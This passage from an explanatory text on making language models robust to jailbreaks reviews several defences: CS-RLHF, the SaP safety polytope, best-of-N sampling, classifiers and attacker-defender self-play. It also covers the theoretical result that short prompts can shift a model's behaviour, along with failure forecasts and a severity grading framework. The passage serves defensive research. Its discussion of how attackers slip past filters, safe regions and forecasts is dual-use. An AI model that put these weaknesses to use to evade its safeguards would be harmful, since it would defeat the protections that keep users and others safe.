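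Pandit and colleagues also describe a best-of-N version that applies the penalty to each of N responses and returns the one with the highest r − λ max(c − d, 0). If at least one response is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones, but only as measured by the cost model. The guarantee also fails if every response is unsafe. For example, if N is 10 and an attack makes each response unsafe with an independent probability of 90%, all ten are unsafe 35% of the time. The system could then return a refusal, the kind of fallback described earlier for InferenceGuard.

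### Measured robustness of CS-RLHF

The best evidence comes from a test on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak prompts, that used human reviewers and an independent safety classifier, WildGuard. Pandit and colleagues trained four policies to separate the effects of the cost model and the penalty.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (reviewers) | Safe and helpful (reviewers) | Safe (WildGuard) |
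|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The full method gave unsafe responses to 17 of the 200 prompts, compared with 86 for Safe RLHF. Each of the two changes helped on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate gains. On another 120 jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98, but CS-RLHF's own cost model scored that test.

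The improvement didn't reduce helpfulness. Human judges compared the two models' responses to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. They found CS-RLHF more helpful on 602 and Safe RLHF more helpful on 503, and preferred CS-RLHF on harmlessness by 677 to 455. In a further test, raising λ to 30 put every response in the cost model's safe range but made many of them much less helpful.

These gains are substantial, but they don't follow from the theorem. The published settings give the limit d as −0.4 and −0.5. If these values are meant literally, every possible mean cost is above the limit, so the penalty never switches off and the method trains with a constant weight on the cost. If the minus sign is only a convention and the limit is 0.5, half of the responses could have a cost of 1 without any penalty.

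The results also apply only to fixed lists of prompts. Someone who studies the finished model could look for prompts outside those lists, and Pandit and colleagues warn that their models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve. The test was somewhat favourable because 200 prompts in their own dataset followed a design similar to JailbreakBench's.

### Limits on internal representations

Chen and colleagues place the constraint inside the model. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), leaves the model's weights unchanged and defines a safe region for its hidden states. A small trained layer, the concept encoder, turns a hidden state into a vector of features f. The state is in the safe region if

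φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k for every k,

where φ_k is a direction and ξ_k is a threshold. Each inequality defines one flat side, or facet, of the region. The encoder, directions and thresholds are learned from texts labelled safe or unsafe. A safe text should satisfy all the inequalities, and an unsafe text should violate at least one.

SaP checks the hidden state before each new token. If the state is outside the region, SaP looks for the nearest state inside it, and the model continues from there. In practice, the search takes only a few approximate steps, so the corrected state may still be outside.

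The idea of a safe region with flat sides comes from constrained Markov decision processes, where a random mixture of safe policies is also safe on average. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a language model's hidden states, because a state halfway between two safe ones could lead to a harmful response. Chen and colleagues therefore assume the region has flat sides, and support this with evidence that language models often represent concepts as directions.

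SaP was tested against nine attack methods, including one adaptive method used only for testing. For each model, the training data included attacks from the three most effective of the other methods.

| Model | Attack success without SaP | Attack success with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, changed by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Refusing whenever the hidden state was outside the region, however, lowered Ministral-8B's MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%.

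A more accurate safety classifier can be a weaker defence. On Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural network classified 97.3% of test examples correctly, compared with 91.2% for SaP. But when Chen and colleagues used each to correct hidden states, SaP defended the models better.

SaP sometimes made the model's text incoherent under attack, especially with Ministral-8B. If the evaluation counted incoherent answers as failed attacks, the low attack success rates partly reflect a loss of usable output. Chen and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee. An attacker who knew the safe region could search for prompts that keep the hidden states inside it but still produce harmful responses.

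### A theoretical limit on alignment

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can ever make a model safe against all prompts. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a harmful component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P(s) = αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s),

where α is the harmful component's weight before any prompt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the harmful component after a prompt s are

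( α / (1 − α) ) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

A prompt that is much more typical of the harmful component can therefore outweigh a tiny α.

The theorem makes two further assumptions. The harmful component must have an average behaviour score of at most γ after every possible prompt, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), with γ below 0. The two components must also remain distinguishable, so that each additional sentence typical of the harmful component raises ln(P₋/P₊) by more than β on average. (In earlier sections, α and β had other meanings.) Some prompt of length

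( ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4 ) / β

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

This result is troubling because the length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If ln(1/α) is 30 and β is 10, α is about one in ten trillion, but the formula gives a length of only 3.4 sentences for ε = 0.1. Making α another million times smaller adds just 1.4 sentences.

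Several common defences force an attacker to use a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. A fixed safety instruction increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals strengthen the well-behaved component, so the attacker needs more text. Returning the best of n responses adds (ln n)/β sentences, which is less than half a sentence for n = 100 and β = 10. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that this method, best-of-N, comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference model. A method can therefore be nearly optimal on that trade-off and still add little protection against a prompt chosen by an attacker.

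### How much the theorem covers

The abstract of Wolf and colleagues' paper applies the result to any behaviour that has a finite probability, within the limits of their framework. Those limits exclude, for example, a model that makes each sentence harmful with a probability of 0.1%, whatever came before. Harm is possible, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no persistently harmful component. The probability of n harmful sentences in a row is 0.001ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed α above zero fits.

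Real language models do respond to context, so the assumption is more plausible for them, but it has to be established for each kind of harm. Ordinary sampling and a finite Lagrange multiplier both leave a harmful answer with positive probability, which isn't enough to establish the assumption.

Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two components from a real model, so they substituted separately trained models. For Llama 2 13B chat, a fit to the data predicted that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behaviour, and the behaviour changed at about that length. The behaviours were expressions of disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the results don't show that a few sentences would unlock dangerous technical instructions. But the formula gives an upper bound, so shorter prompts may also work.

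Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in a model after training with human feedback than before. They conjecture that such training makes harmful behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

The theorem concerns text sampled from a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't cover a separate filter that can block every response. *Explained*, a November 2026 Business Standard article by Kumari, describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and responses. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 prompts still succeeded, and an attacker can try to fool the filter as well as the model.

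### Forecasts of rare failures

Jones and colleagues forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt in a large set by extending a straight line through the riskiest test prompts. The line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of cases above a high score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Their score is −ln(−ln p), where p is a prompt's failure probability, so if the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the worst prompt's −ln p by the same factor.

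Suppose the failure probability p is at least one in a million for the riskiest 1% of prompts and at least one in 10,000 for the riskiest 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts should fail about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could predict these rates even if no test response was harmful, provided the tests measured such small probabilities.

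The same extreme-value method predicts what share of prompts will have a failure probability above a threshold, which is the quantity a chance constraint limits. Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, in cases where no test prompt had crossed the threshold. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of thousands for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. For the worst prompt, the extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the simpler method 72%.

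Most of these tests measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's failure probability would exceed 50%.

A forecast of this kind covers some attackers. If someone uses a known program to generate 100,000 jailbreak attempts without looking at the results, the developer can sample from the same program and extrapolate. But an attacker who learns from each response draws from a different distribution. Suppose one prompt always works but has a probability of one in a trillion under the test distribution. It has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among a billion random prompts, so it barely affects the forecast, but an attacker who finds it can send it every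 time.

Jones and colleagues point out that searching directly for harmful prompts may find failures too rare to occur in normal use, or miss failures by searching in the wrong place. A successful search proves that the worst-case risk is at least as high as the failure probability on the prompt it found, but an unsuccessful search sets no upper limit on that risk.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

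Instead of searching once, a developer can train an attacker model alongside the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) takes this approach. In its simplest form, the attacker earns a reward when its prompt leads to a harmful response, and the defender earns one when it doesn't. The two are then playing a zero-sum game for

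min over π of max over x in X of risk(π at x).

At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the attacker's success rate is v, no prompt in X can succeed more often than v against the defender's policy, because otherwise the attacker would switch to it. An equilibrium with v ≤ d would therefore meet the worst-case requirement at the start of this section for every prompt in X, including those that never appeared in training.

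Training may not reach an equilibrium, however. Suppose the defender can follow policy A or B, and the attacker has two kinds of attack.

| | Success of attack 1 | Success of attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 50% |
| Policy B | 50% | 10% |

If the attacker uses attack 1, the defender moves to policy A. The attacker then switches to attack 2, the defender moves to policy B, and the cycle repeats. Choosing A or B at random with equal probability limits each attack to a 30% success rate, but a developer who deploys the final checkpoint may get a policy that fails half the time against one of the attacks. Lagrangian training has the same problem when the policy alternates between two routes.

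The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can find the best prompt anywhere in X. A trained attacker finds only prompts it has learned to write, so self-play can converge while better attacks remain undiscovered. The robotics experiments suggested this risk, since policies trained against one attacker often had higher costs under another. There is a further gap if the classifier misses certain kinds of harm, because neither model's training then accounts for them.

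A defender rewarded only for safety could win by refusing everything, so a useful defender also needs a reward for helpfulness. With that reward added, the equilibrium no longer limits risk by itself. Under a combined score r − λc, the defender accepts an increase of one percentage point in the risk of harm on a prompt whenever the response earns more than 0.01λ in additional reward. The developer still has to choose or adjust λ to keep the risk within the limit.

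### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Attack success rates don't distinguish a jailbreak that produces an insult from one that helps someone break into a computer system. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a framework for grading jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards. According to Kumari, version 1.0 scores each jailbreak on four factors:

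- **Capability gain:** what new or restricted capability it unlocks.
- **Capability scope:** how broad or powerful that capability is.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily others can find and reproduce it.

The scores help developers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time but reveals only textbook material may be less urgent than one that works 5% of the time and produces a working attack on a company's network. The framework grades jailbreaks that have already succeeded, so it doesn't estimate how many others remain undiscovered. The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and has invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

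The severity of a jailbreak also depends on the system around the model. Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. The same prompt may produce only objectionable text in a chatbot but expose customer records if the model is an agent with access to a company's database.
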